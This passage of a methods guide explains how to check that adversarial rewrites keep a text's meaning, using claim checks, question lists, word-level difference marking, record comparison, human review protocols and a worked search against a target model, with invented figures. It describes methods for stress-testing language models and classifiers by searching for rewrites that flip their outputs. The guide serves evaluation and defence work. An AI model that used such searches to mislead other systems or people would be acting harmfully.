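2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Check whether the rewrite, read as a whole, supports each claim. An entailment model, a language model or a person can do this.
4. Swap the texts. Split the rewrite into claims and check each one against the whole original.

Step 3 finds what the rewrite has dropped, and step 4 finds what it has added. These are the claims from the original Denby passage:

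| Claim from the original | Does the rewrite support it? |
|---|---|
| Helen Brandt inspected the bypass valve at the Denby station on Monday. | Yes |
| Brandt measured a leak of 12 litres an hour from the Denby bypass valve. | Yes |
| The Denby manual permits leaks of up to 20 litres an hour, except on the emergency pump's line. | Yes |
| The Denby bypass valve feeds the emergency pump. | No |
| Brandt ordered a new bypass valve for the Denby station. | Yes |
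| Brandt ordered it because the manual permits no leak on its line. | No |
| The Denby night crew must add 12 litres of water to the tank every hour until the new valve arrives. | No |

In the other direction, only the claim that Brandt ordered the valve from the manufacturer fails. The rewrite's last sentence passes because the original also requires the crew to add 12 litres every hour. A tester who ran only step 4 would therefore not notice that the rewrite omits the instruction's end point and the link to the emergency pump.

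Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A text would support the claim "She measured a leak of 12 litres an hour" even if it described a different woman measuring a leak from a different valve. The claim "The manual permits no leak" is worse because it omits "on that line", so it isn't true even of the original.

*Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) quotes a news article that contains a less obvious case. The article describes the problem of losing radio contact with a drone, then quotes a roboticist who says that an off-the-shelf drone will "just keep going and crash into the ground". Read alone, the quote means that such drones always crash, because the condition that the drone has lost contact is in the previous sentence. A simplified version of the article adds the condition to the sentence but omits "off-the-shelf", so the claim now covers every drone that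 loses contact. A checker that reduced both sentences to "the drone will crash" would detect no difference.

Language models often lose qualifications like these when they relay what someone else has said. Su (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight models on tasks that included relaying testimony, and found that the models dropped the witnesses' stated limitations from as many as 65% of the claims they cited. Explicit instructions reduced such failures but didn't eliminate them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a similar loss when one AI agent hands work to another. The record can still mention the subject of a finding but state the finding more weakly. A model that splits a text into claims could make the same mistake, although that is a different task.

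One easy control is to check every claim against the text it came from. If the original doesn't support a claim, the model that split the text has made an error. This check would catch "The manual permits no leak" and a claim that has lost the word "may". It won't catch "The night crew must add 12 litres every hour", because the original supports it. For the claims that matter most, a person should compare the wording with the source and look for missing conditions.

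Checking many claims also makes false alarms likely. Suppose each version of a document contains 40 claims, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of claims that the other version supports. Checking every claim in both versions takes 80 checks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a perfectly faithful rewrite is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. A rule that discards any rewrite with a failed claim would therefore throw away more than half of the good ones. It is better to give the failed claims a second look.

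How often the checker misses an error depends on the type of change. If a rewriter changes the leak from 12 litres to 15, neither text supports the other's claim, so the checker has two chances to catch the error. An omission gives it only one, because the rewrite adds no new claim to check. If the checker misses a tenth of unsupported claims, it will miss a tenth of omissions but perhaps only a hundredth of altered details. The second figure is optimistic, because a checker that misjudges a pair of texts in one direction may well misjudge it in the other.

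Splitting a text into separate claims also loses the connections between them, which is why checking facts one at a time failed on Zheng and colleagues' shuffled summaries. The table gives the reason Brandt ordered the valve only because someone thought to include it. A model that lists claims from single sentences may leave it out.

### Questions about the original

A tester can instead write questions about the original, answer them from both texts, and compare the answers. If Q is the list of questions and A(x, q) is the answer to question q from text x, the rewrite's score is

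score = (1/|Q|) · Σ ρ(A(x′, q), A(x, q))

where the sum runs over the questions, and ρ compares two answers. In the simplest version, ρ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Here are four questions about the Denby passage:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the leak? | 12 litres an hour | 12 litres an hour |
| What did Brandt order? | A new bypass valve | A new bypass valve |
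| How large a leak does the manual permit from the bypass valve? | None | Unclear |
| How long must the night crew keep adding water? | Until the new valve arrives | Not stated |

The rewrite scores 50%. If the list had contained only the first two questions, it would have scored 100%.

The wording of a question can also hide an error. Suppose the third question were "How large a leak does the manual permit from the bypass valve, which feeds the emergency pump?" This question supplies the fact that the rewrite left out, so a reader of either text would answer "none". Questions should contain no information that the rewrite is supposed to provide.

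None of these questions reveals that the rewrite added "from the manufacturer", because nothing in the original would prompt a question about the supplier. As with claims, the tester can find additions by swapping the texts, writing questions about the rewrite and trying to answer them from the original.

Agrawal and Carpuat tried the method with human readers. They took 60 paragraphs from newspaper articles, each with three multiple-choice questions, and had nine systems simplify them. They recruited 112 native English speakers, who each read six texts and answered the questions. Some read the originals, some read versions that a person had simplified, and the rest read a system's output. Besides the four answers, readers could mark a question as unanswerable from the text.

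| Version | Correct | Marked unanswerable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 78.3% | 12.2% |
| Simplified by a person | 77.2% | 14.4% |
| MUSS, the best system | 76.1% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% | 15.0% |
| Keep It Simple, the worst system | 20.5% | 64.4% |

The first row matters most for a tester, because people got more than a fifth of the questions wrong even with the original in front of them. A wrong answer from a reader of the rewrite therefore doesn't show that the rewrite is at fault. Agrawal and Carpuat conclude that even the best system loses some of the meaning, because readers marked about 14% of the questions as unanswerable from its output. But the share was slightly higher for the human simplifications, so that figure alone is weak evidence of lost meaning. Of the questions that readers could answer from both human-written versions, they marked about 8% as unanswerable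 from the best system's output, which is better evidence. Some of that 8% could be chance, since only one person answered each question for each version.

The study clearly identified the worst system, whose output was little more than half as long as the originals, but it couldn't distinguish between the good ones. Readers of the originals answered 141 of 180 questions correctly, and readers of the best system's output answered 137, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agrawal and Carpuat found that the ranking of the systems stabilized after about 120 questions. Three questions are far too few to judge a single rewrite, unless several people answer each one.

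The questions also covered only part of each text, and Agrawal and Carpuat state that their score doesn't measure completeness. The original drone article lists pipelines, telephone lines and bridges among the things drones could inspect, and the simplified version omits the pipelines. A question about what the drones will do doesn't detect this omission, because its correct answer mentions only bridges and telephone lines. Another question is about what happens to "a typical drone" that loses contact, so it doesn't detect the loss of "off-the-shelf" either.

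### Letting a model write the questions

Writing questions by hand is slow, so Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, automated the process for translated paragraphs. Their method, TREQA, works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions, with draft answers, about the source text, a trusted translation of it, or both. In one version it also sees the translations under test, so that it can aim at the places where they differ.
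2. A model answers each question again from the source or the trusted translation, and these answers replace the drafts.
3. The same model answers each question from the translation under test.
4. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scores how well each pair of answers matches on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is the translation's score.

The researchers used pairs of translations for which experts had already chosen the better one, and counted how often TREQA agreed. On 180 pairs of literary paragraphs translated into English, TREQA's best version agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. COMET, a widely used measure trained on human ratings of single sentences, agreed 62.2% of the time. The difference is five pairs, so the two are about equally good.

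On a second collection, from older novels, asking a model directly worked better. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed the translations directly, it agreed with the experts 62.0% of the time for German, 54.0% for French and 61.3% for Russian. The best TREQA results were 52.0%, 47.3% and 58.7%. So splitting the comparison into questions doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. The figures probably understate how well the method can detect changes of meaning within one language, because these models date from 2024 and experts may prefer a literary translation for its style as well as its accuracy.

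TREQA's failures are more useful to a tester than its overall scores. Some questions missed the error, and others repeated it, which made the faulty translation look right. When the question writer saw the translations under test, it tended to copy its draft answers from whichever came first, a problem step 2 is meant to prevent. With those answers, accuracy rose sharply if the better translation came first and dropped below chance if the worse one did.

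Seeing the translations had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4o's agreement with the experts from 59.4% to 65.0% when a trusted translation was available, but lowered the agreement of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, from 57.8% to 46.7% when there was none. The questions also changed from run to run, even at settings meant to make the model's output repeatable, which changed the scores.

A tester can get most of the benefit by using two lists of questions. The first is fixed and written before any rewriting. The second covers the places where a particular rewrite departs from the original. The reference answers for both should come from the original.

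### Marking the differences

Both methods so far depend on someone choosing what to check. A tester could avoid that choice by marking every word in either text whose meaning has no match in the other. In principle this covers everything, but people find it difficult and the models that researchers have tested do it badly.

*SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) contains 224 documents from Swiss government websites, each in English, German, French and Italian. The versions are supposed to match, but some contain translation errors or have missed an update. In one case, the German page has a paragraph on how smartphones send their location in an emergency call, and the English page lacks it. Annotators compared the English version with each of the others and gave every word a label from 0 (same meaning) to 5 (completely different or missing from the other text). They marked about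 10–17% of the words as different.

The researchers then had models produce the same labels. The simplest method they tried, DiffAlign, is closely related to BERTScore. It represents each token a of one text and each token b of the other by vectors h(a) and h(b), and calculates

difference(a) = 1 − max cos(h(a), h(b))

where the maximum is over all the tokens b. Unlike BERTScore, DiffAlign doesn't average these values, so a poorly matched word remains visible however long the text is.

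The table shows how well each system's labels correlated with the annotators' labels, where 100 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Each range covers the three language pairs. The synthetic documents come from an earlier benchmark, and each has up to five sentences joined together.

| System | Synthetic documents | Government documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on synthetic documents | 78.2 to 81.6 | 1.1 to 5.3 |
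| GPT-4o, with three examples | 40.5 to 43.0 | 1.2 to 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with three examples | 26.9 to 29.3 | −2.2 to 7.4 |
| DiffAlign, using the LaBSE encoder | 40.6 to 45.3 | 8.2 to 25.6 |

For English and French, the system that did best on the synthetic documents scored more than 78 points lower on the real government documents, where it was almost useless. Language can't explain the drop, because the synthetic set used the same language pairs. The government documents were much longer, averaging around 400 words, and had proportionally fewer differences. GPT-4o-mini had also been trained on documents built in the same way as the synthetic test, so it may have learned how such documents are constructed.

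The output format may be part of the problem. The language models had to produce exactly one label per token, and they returned the wrong number of labels for 2.1% to 7.4% of the government texts. They also tended to leave differences unmarked, especially near the end of a document. A newer model, or one that could describe the differences in words, might do better. The researchers tested two reasoning models, but only on the synthetic documents.

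The result also matters for calibration, because a tester who plants changes in documents to measure a checker is using synthetic data too. A checker that finds nearly all of the planted changes could still miss many that a rewriter makes unintentionally, so the controls should include some real errors from earlier rewrites.

People did much better than the models but still disagreed considerably with each other. For each language pair, two annotators labelled the same 25 documents, and their labels correlated at 56 for German, 44 for French and 65 for Italian. The German figure was 9 before the researchers replaced one set of labels with a new annotator's. Even then, one annotator marked 348 stretches of text in the German pairs and the other marked 139, and only 27 matched exactly.

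The annotators' disagreements were mostly about where a difference began and ended, or whether it was worth marking. When they marked roughly the same words, their ratings of the difference's size correlated at 76 to 90. A tester who uses this method should therefore combine two people's marks and discuss each one, instead of keeping only the marks they share. Each annotator spent 20 to 35 hours on a little over half of the documents, or very roughly 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

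An omission leaves nothing to mark in the rewrite, so the annotator has to mark both texts. In the Denby example, the words "the bypass valve feeds" appear only in the original. Reordering is harder to represent because every word still has a match after a sentence moves.

### Comparing records

Some documents have a regular enough structure for a program to turn them into records, which are easy to compare. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* presents DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with a separate program for each of 52 types of document, including recipes, accounting ledgers and film subtitles. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the similarity score, and tips for 20%. Reordering the ingredients or changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not change the score, but changing the butter to 800 g lowers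 it considerably.

The researchers used these programs to test how well models preserve a document while editing it. They needed no model answers, because each test was a round trip:

1. Give the model a document and an edit, such as splitting a ledger into one file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, give it the result and the reverse edit, such as merging the files back in date order.
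3. Convert the original and the reconstructed document into records and compare them. A perfect model would get the original back and score 100%.
4. Carry on from the reconstructed document with another pair of edits.

Nineteen models each took documents through ten round trips, or 20 edits. On average, the documents lost half of their similarity to the originals. Those edited by the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, lost 19%, 27% and 29%, an average of 25%. With GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens lost 9% after 20 edits, while documents of about 10,000 tokens lost 40%.

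Weak models did damage mostly by deleting content, but for the Claude 4.6 models, missing content explained only about a quarter of the loss. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong, so a check for missing items would overlook most of the damage. For every model, at least 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each lost ten points or more, so a tester who inspects a few rewrites and finds them clean can't assume that the others are.

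These figures come from editing tasks, so they don't estimate how often a paraphrase changes the meaning. A round trip needs an edit that can be reversed exactly, which a paraphrase can't be, because many different originals could lead to the same paraphrase. The comparison of records is the useful part for an adversarial test, and a tester can apply it directly to the original and the rewrite.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying their own work. It also notes that the average loss for Python code was below 1%. Newer models probably do better, since the final scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months of releases. But *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark for agents that edit documents,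 reports that performance still falls substantially when a task has many dependent steps or requires the agent to preserve the document's structure.

### Records against general-purpose scores

The DELEGATE-52 researchers also checked whether a general-purpose similarity score could replace their 52 programs. They compared several such scores with the programs' scores on 9,851 reconstructed documents. A GPT-5.4 judge came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.63. On a harder subset of reconstructions within 20% of the original's length, its correlation fell to 0.47. BERTScore did worst on that subset, at 0.28, probably in part because its encoder read only the first 512 tokens.

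Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. For the GPT-5.4 judge, this is about 40% on the full sample and 22% on the harder subset. The paper's headline claim that generic measures capture at most 25% of the variance is therefore true only of the harder subset. That subset is more relevant here because an adversarial rewrite is usually about as long as the original.

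The comparison assumes that the programs are right, but some of the disagreement may come from details the programs ignore. Still, the direction of the judges' errors fits other evidence. Judges and embeddings tended to give high scores to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors.

Simple rules can't fill in the record from ordinary prose, so a language model has to do it. Its output can then vary between runs, as Aksoy and colleagues found when a model extracted facts from the same text twice. A record with fixed fields should vary less than an open-ended list of facts, since it leaves fewer choices to the model. The tester can check this by having the model fill in the record several times from the same text.

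A reader filling in the Denby station's maintenance log from the original would enter zero for the permitted leak. A careful reader using the rewrite at the start of this section would have to leave that field blank, so comparing the two logs catches the most serious error. The comparison misses the supplier error and the missing end point of the night crew's task, because the log has no fields for them.

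### Combining the methods

| Method | Cost | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in both directions | One check per claim, each against a whole text | Nearly everything that either text states | Order, emphasis and causes that no claim mentions; conditions lost in splitting |
| Questions | Writing the list, then two answers per question | Only the topics on the list | Additions, unless the tester also writes questions about the rewrite |
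| Marked differences | Perhaps 10 to 15 minutes of a person's time for 400 words | Every word of both texts | Changes in order; anything one annotator considers trivial |
| Records | A program or form for each type of document, then very little | Only the fields in the record | Everything without a field; errors in filling it in |

Claims and questions complement each other because checking claims in both directions finds changes that nobody anticipated, while a fixed list of questions shows whether a change matters for the task. In the Denby rewrite, "from the manufacturer" fails the claim check but doesn't change any answer about compliance, so a tester who only needs the correct output to stay the same can leave it in. The missing link to the emergency pump fails both checks, so the tester has to restore it.

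In an adversarial search, the checks that take the least work should come first. Kaneko's search tried 256 abstracts for each paper, and checking them all at 80 claims per comparison would take more than 20,000 calls per paper. Comparing a record of the numbers, names and rules takes little enough work to do for every candidate. The claim and question checks can then be kept for the few candidates that pass and also change the target model's output. Marking every difference by hand makes sense only for a small sample of those, mainly to find out what the other checks miss.

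## Human review and the reporting of results

Automatic checks rely on the assumption that a text very similar to the original has the same correct output. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which describes a framework for testing misinformation classifiers, notes that people would otherwise have to relabel every altered text. Even with this assumption, someone has to ask annotators how much change is acceptable for each task.

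A 2024 competition based on this framework showed that the assumption can fail badly. Entrants altered news articles, Twitter threads and other texts to make classifiers change their labels. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) report that their altered texts scored 0.68 to 0.86 out of 1 on an automatic measure of meaning, but people judged that only 11% of them kept the meaning. For example, one edit changed a professional athlete to a professional maid.

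The texts had six sentences on average, and the automatic measure averaged its scores over sentences, so one false sentence had little effect on a text's score. Lewoniewski and colleagues argue that most of a text's meaning survives when one sentence changes. Most of the text does stay the same, but one task was to decide whether evidence supports a claim, and a single negation can reverse the answer.

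People are therefore necessary, and for some tasks their judgment is final. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that whether an altered text keeps its label is inherently a human decision. This is nearly true by definition for film reviews, since a review is positive if readers take it to be positive, but it is less true of questions that need expertise. Crowd workers can't settle whether two descriptions of a tumour call for the same treatment, and the Denby leak doesn't comply with the manual just because most of them say it does. The tester, not the reviewers, has to decide what a rewrite must preserve.

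### How to ask about meaning

The wording of the question put to reviewers strongly affects their ratings. Morris and colleagues noticed that earlier studies often asked people to rate how similar two texts were. This favours attacks that swap words, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. By that standard, "The manual permits a leak" and "The manual permits no leak" are similar, even though they contradict each other.

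Morris and colleagues instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes between two passages preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each pair, seeing the texts side by side with the differences highlighted. The researchers proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, which repeatedly selects and recombines the most successful altered texts, averaged 2.70.

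The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter settings for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity between the original and altered texts at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original settings | Meaning rating, strict settings | Attack success, original settings | Attack success, strict settings |
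|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Reviews of businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two entailment datasets, success fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%.

The success rate depends heavily on the filter. When the researchers removed only the limit on word similarity, success rose again to between 53% and 87%. The table doesn't prove that most of the original successes were invalid, because a strict filter also rejects some valid texts, and nobody counted how many. A set of texts averaging above 4 can also include some whose meaning has changed.

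Published success rates are hard to compare when attacks use different constraints. TextFooler reported a higher rate than GeneticAttack because its filter was more lenient, not because it searched better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose settings and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones.

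A single person's rating is weak evidence. With the original settings, only about five of the ten judges on average chose the most popular of the five answers.

### Labels and suspicion

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-swapping attacks. The texts were reviews of films and services, each at most 50 words long. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and said whether each was positive or negative.

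Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for roughly 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on the altered texts, and counting all 28% as invalid would overstate the attacks' effect.

The attacks also differed widely. For BAE and CLARE, participants chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. Both attacks have a language model fill in blanks, and a word can fit a blank without meaning the same as the word it replaces. For TextFooler, participants chose the correct label 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts. But when they compared TextFooler's texts with the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. These texts might therefore pass a test that requires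 only the same label, though many should fail if the test requires the same meaning.

The participants also said whether they thought a computer had altered each text. They suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Suspicion matters mainly for texts such as phishing emails or fake reviews, which have to get past a classifier and also convince a reader.

Suspicion is also a matter of degree. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, collected ratings for 603 short film reviews and four altered versions of each. The scale ran from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The share of texts that count as suspicious depends on where we divide the scale:

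| Ratings that count as suspicious | Altered texts | Unaltered texts | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 or 5 | 27% | 17% | 10 points |
| 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% | 10 points |

An author could report 27% to make the attacks look subtle or 71% to make them look crude. The difference from unaltered texts is the same either way, so it is the more useful figure.

Instructions can shift the ratings too. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues correctly told people that most of the texts were altered. Unaltered texts received an average rating of 2.42 in that survey, compared with 2.05 in the main one. Similarity scores cannot replace human ratings, because suspicion had almost no correlation with BERTScore (−0.09) or any other measure the researchers tried.

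Little of this evidence comes from long texts. The film reviews in Tonni and colleagues' study averaged 21 words, and Morris and colleagues asked about suspicion only for single sentences because judging longer texts takes too much time.

### What reviewers overlook

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The wrong name fits the story well enough that people don't check it. Readers can miss a change in meaning in a coherent rewrite in a similar way. For example, a reader who expects a manual to set limits on leaks may not notice that a limit now applies to a different valve.

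Reviewers miss many changes even in short texts with awkward substitutions. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants who suspected a text had been altered identified only 45% of the altered words. In a separate task, they were told how many words the attack had altered and still found only 52%. A language model's rewrite contains fewer odd words, so reviewers who see only the rewrite will probably miss more changes.

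Seeing the original helps reviewers less as texts get longer. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a test in which crowd workers rated the similarity of two texts from 1 to 5, with some identical pairs included as a control.

| Texts | Average length of dataset | Identical pair | Original and altered text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News items | 43 words | 4.96 | 3.29 |
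| Film reviews | 258 words | 4.13 | 3.40 |

The workers should have given every identical pair a 5. They nearly did for the news items, but not for the reviews, probably because it is harder to check that two long texts match. Without this control, the altered reviews and news items seem to have changed by about the same amount. But the altered news items scored 1.67 points lower than the identical pairs, and the altered reviews only 0.73 lower. This is consistent with the attack replacing about 15% of the words in the news items and 3% of those in the reviews.

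Highlighting the changes doesn't make people agree either. For *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras showed people each original beside its altered version, with the changed words in colour, and asked how close the two were. Disagreement was the average distance of three people's ratings from the middle one, which can range from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.33. For film reviews it was 0.61, the same as when people had judged how suspicious the text seemed without seeing the original.

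Asking raters how close two texts are is vague, which may explain much of their disagreement. In one customer review, the attack changed goods imported "from the us and china" to "from the us and porcelain". One rater might call the texts close because most of the words are the same, while another might call them very different because the sentence no longer makes sense. Both would notice the error if asked whether the goods still came from the same countries.

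### A review protocol for long texts

In *Evaluating Document Simplification*, Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2024) studied whether simplified Wikipedia articles kept their meaning. They had people compare single paragraphs of three to six sentences, because comparing full documents would be too difficult for many crowd workers. They asked yes-or-no questions because people interpret the points on a rating scale differently.

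The human answers also corrected the automatic scores, which had been higher for two systems that simplified a paragraph at a time. People judged that these systems kept the meaning 63% and 68% of the time, compared with 73% and 76% for two systems that worked sentence by sentence.

Cripwell and colleagues acknowledge that comparing paragraphs can hide effects that span a document. For example, information that seems to be missing from one paragraph may appear in another. They expected this to be uncommon because most of their systems worked through a document piece by piece. A rewriter that can rearrange the whole text may often move information between paragraphs, so reviewers also need to consider the full document.

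The following protocol keeps the paragraph comparison and adds that step:

1. State the definition of preserved meaning, and give reviewers a few borderline cases with the right verdict.
2. Give the rewrite alone to one group of reviewers. They do the target model's task and report anything unclear or contradictory. Mix in some originals without identifying them.
3. Align the paragraphs of the two texts by content, and have a second group compare them using specific questions.
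4. Have the second group answer a few questions about the whole document.
5. Include control pairs, some identical, some faithful and some with planted errors.
6. Have two people review each text independently and a third settle any disagreement. Record how often the first two agreed before anyone discussed the text.

Different people should do steps 2 and 3, because someone who has read the original can fill a gap in the rewrite without noticing. For example, someone who remembers that the bypass valve feeds the emergency pump could answer the compliance question even if the rewrite omits that fact.

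The originals in step 2 show how many mistakes reviewers would make anyway.

These questions suit most documents:

| For each aligned paragraph | For the whole document |
|---|---|
| Does the rewrite leave out anything that the definition protects? | Is anything that seemed to be missing still absent? |
| Does it add a claim? | Does anything that had one name in the original now have two? |
| Is any claim more certain, less certain, broader or narrower? | Do any two passages of the rewrite contradict each other? |
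| Does any name, number or pronoun now refer to something else? | Has the order of events changed? |
| Has a reason, exception or condition changed? | Has the correct output changed? |

A "yes" answer always indicates a possible problem, and the reviewer should quote the words responsible. Quoting them also makes disagreements easier to resolve, since the annotators of the Swiss government pages disagreed more about where a difference was than about its size.

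The controls let the tester estimate how many texts are really valid. Suppose reviewers approve a share s of the faithful rewrites and a share m of those with planted errors, so m is their miss rate. If v is the true share of valid texts, reviewers will approve a share

r = v·s + (1 − v)·m

Solving for v gives

v = (r − m) / (s − m)

For example, if reviewers approve 80% of the texts, 95% of the faithful controls and 35% of the controls with planted errors, the estimate is (0.80 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35), or 75%. If s and m, the approval rates for the two sets of controls, are nearly equal, the reviewers can barely tell good rewrites from bad ones, and no formula can make the estimate reliable.

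Reviewers may not have time to read every text. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) tested paraphrasing attacks that could produce up to 48 successful texts from a single original. A filter picked about 6 to 12 of them that kept most of the variety, and three annotators then judged whether the label had changed. A varied sample helps reviewers find different kinds of error, but it overrepresents rare kinds, so a random sample is better for estimating the share of valid texts.

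### Why searching makes validity worse

Even careful attackers can produce invalid texts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by changing words, and succeeded about half the time. Other people then checked the successful texts and found that only 58% still expressed the original sentiment.

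An automated search has the same incentive and makes many more attempts. Suppose a validity checker wrongly accepts 2% of invalid candidates, and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of n invalid candidates is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Invalid candidates | Chance that at least one passes |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 0.99 |

A perfect target model would change its answer exactly when the correct answer changes. If a search produces 50 candidates with a changed correct answer for each of 200 documents, about 127 documents will have at least one candidate that passes the checker. The reported success rate would be 64%, even though the model made no mistakes.

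In practice, candidates for the same document resemble each other, so the checker's errors won't be independent. If it makes the same decision about every candidate for a document, the chance stays at 2%, however many there are. But a search that builds on accepted candidates will tend to produce more of the errors the checker misses.

Invalid texts also make up a larger share of the successes as target models improve. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 9,000 are valid. The checker accepts 90% of the valid ones and 2% of the invalid ones, and the model changes its answer on half of the invalid ones. If the model gets 1% of the valid texts wrong, the search will find about 81 real errors and 10 false ones. If a better model gets only 0.1% wrong, the search will find about 8 real errors and still 10 false ones. A checker that was good enough for one model may be inadequate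 for a better one, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

Searching for adversarial versions of a text doesn't always damage it noticeably. Kaneko's human raters gave abstracts from the search about the same scores for meaning as ordinary paraphrases. But *Elephant in the Room* compares six attacks, and the text from each became less fluent and kept less of the original content as the researchers tuned the attack to fool classifiers more often. A tester who allows more attempts or stronger edits should therefore measure validity again.

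### A worked test

The following test and its figures are invented. A tester has 200 reports like the Denby passage, ranging from one paragraph to several pages. The target model correctly labels each leak as complying with the manual or not. A search tries up to 50 rewrites of each report and stops when one changes the label.

It succeeds on 120 reports, so the attack success rate is 60%. The tester then runs automatic checks on the 120 rewrites, which leave 72. Reviewers follow the protocol and judge 60 of these valid. The rate of valid successes is 60 out of 200, or 30%. (The share of reviewed texts that are valid, 60 out of 72, is 83%, but that describes the rewrites, not the model.)

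Another set of 200 reports would give a somewhat different figure. For a proportion p from n documents, a 95% confidence interval that also works for fairly small samples is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.3 and n = 200, this gives 24% to 37%. The interval accounts only for random variation in which reports the tester picked, not for reviewers' mistakes.

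Here are the results by length:

| Length | Reports | Changed outputs | Left after checks | Judged valid | Valid success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 300 words | 80 | 40 | 30 | 28 | 35% (25–46%) |
| 301 to 1,000 words | 70 | 43 | 26 | 22 | 31% (22–43%) |
| Over 1,000 words | 50 | 37 | 16 | 10 | 20% (11–33%) |
| All | 200 | 120 | 72 | 60 | 30% (24–37%) |

Counting only changed outputs, the model looks weakest on long reports, where the search succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 50% for short ones. After review, the order reverses to 20% for long reports and 35% for short ones, because most of the successes on long reports were invalid. This doesn't establish that the model handles long reports better, since the difference has a 95% interval of about 0 to 30 points and could be due to chance.

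#### Errors in the checks

The automatic checks rejected 48 rewrites, some of which may have been valid. If reviewers read a random 20 of the 48 and approved 3, that would suggest about 7 of the 48 were valid, which would raise the success rate to about 34%. The search might also have found a valid rewrite for some of these reports if it had continued after its first success. Running the automatic checks during the search is better, but reviewers then have to be even more careful, because the search can exploit the checks' errors.

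Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they approved 38 of 40 faithful controls (95%) and 12 of 40 controls with a planted error (30%). The formula then gives the share of valid rewrites as v = (0.833 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 82%, which is about 59 of the 72 rewrites. This is close to the 60 they approved because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but about 4 of those 60 are probably invalid.

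Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers miss 60% of the real errors, the estimate falls to 48 valid rewrites and the success rate falls to 24%. Testers should show this kind of calculation when the miss rate is in doubt.

#### Comparisons with no search

A success rate of 30% doesn't show how much the search contributed. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The tester therefore runs the model 50 times on each unchanged report, to match the number of attempts in the search. The model gives at least one wrong answer for 18 reports, or 9%. An error rate of 0.2% per run would be enough to cause this, since 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ is about 10%.

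Next, the tester makes 50 ordinary paraphrases of each report without feedback from the model, and applies the same checks and review to those that change the answer. For 34 reports (17%), at least one valid paraphrase changes the answer.

| Test, with up to 50 attempts per report | Reports with a valid change of answer |
|---|---:|
| Unchanged text | 9% |
| Ordinary paraphrases | 17% |
| Search with feedback | 30% |

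So the model has some trouble with ordinary rewording, and more with rewording found by searching for its weaknesses. Comparing the search with a single paraphrase per report would be misleading, because an error is more likely to occur by chance in 50 attempts than in one.

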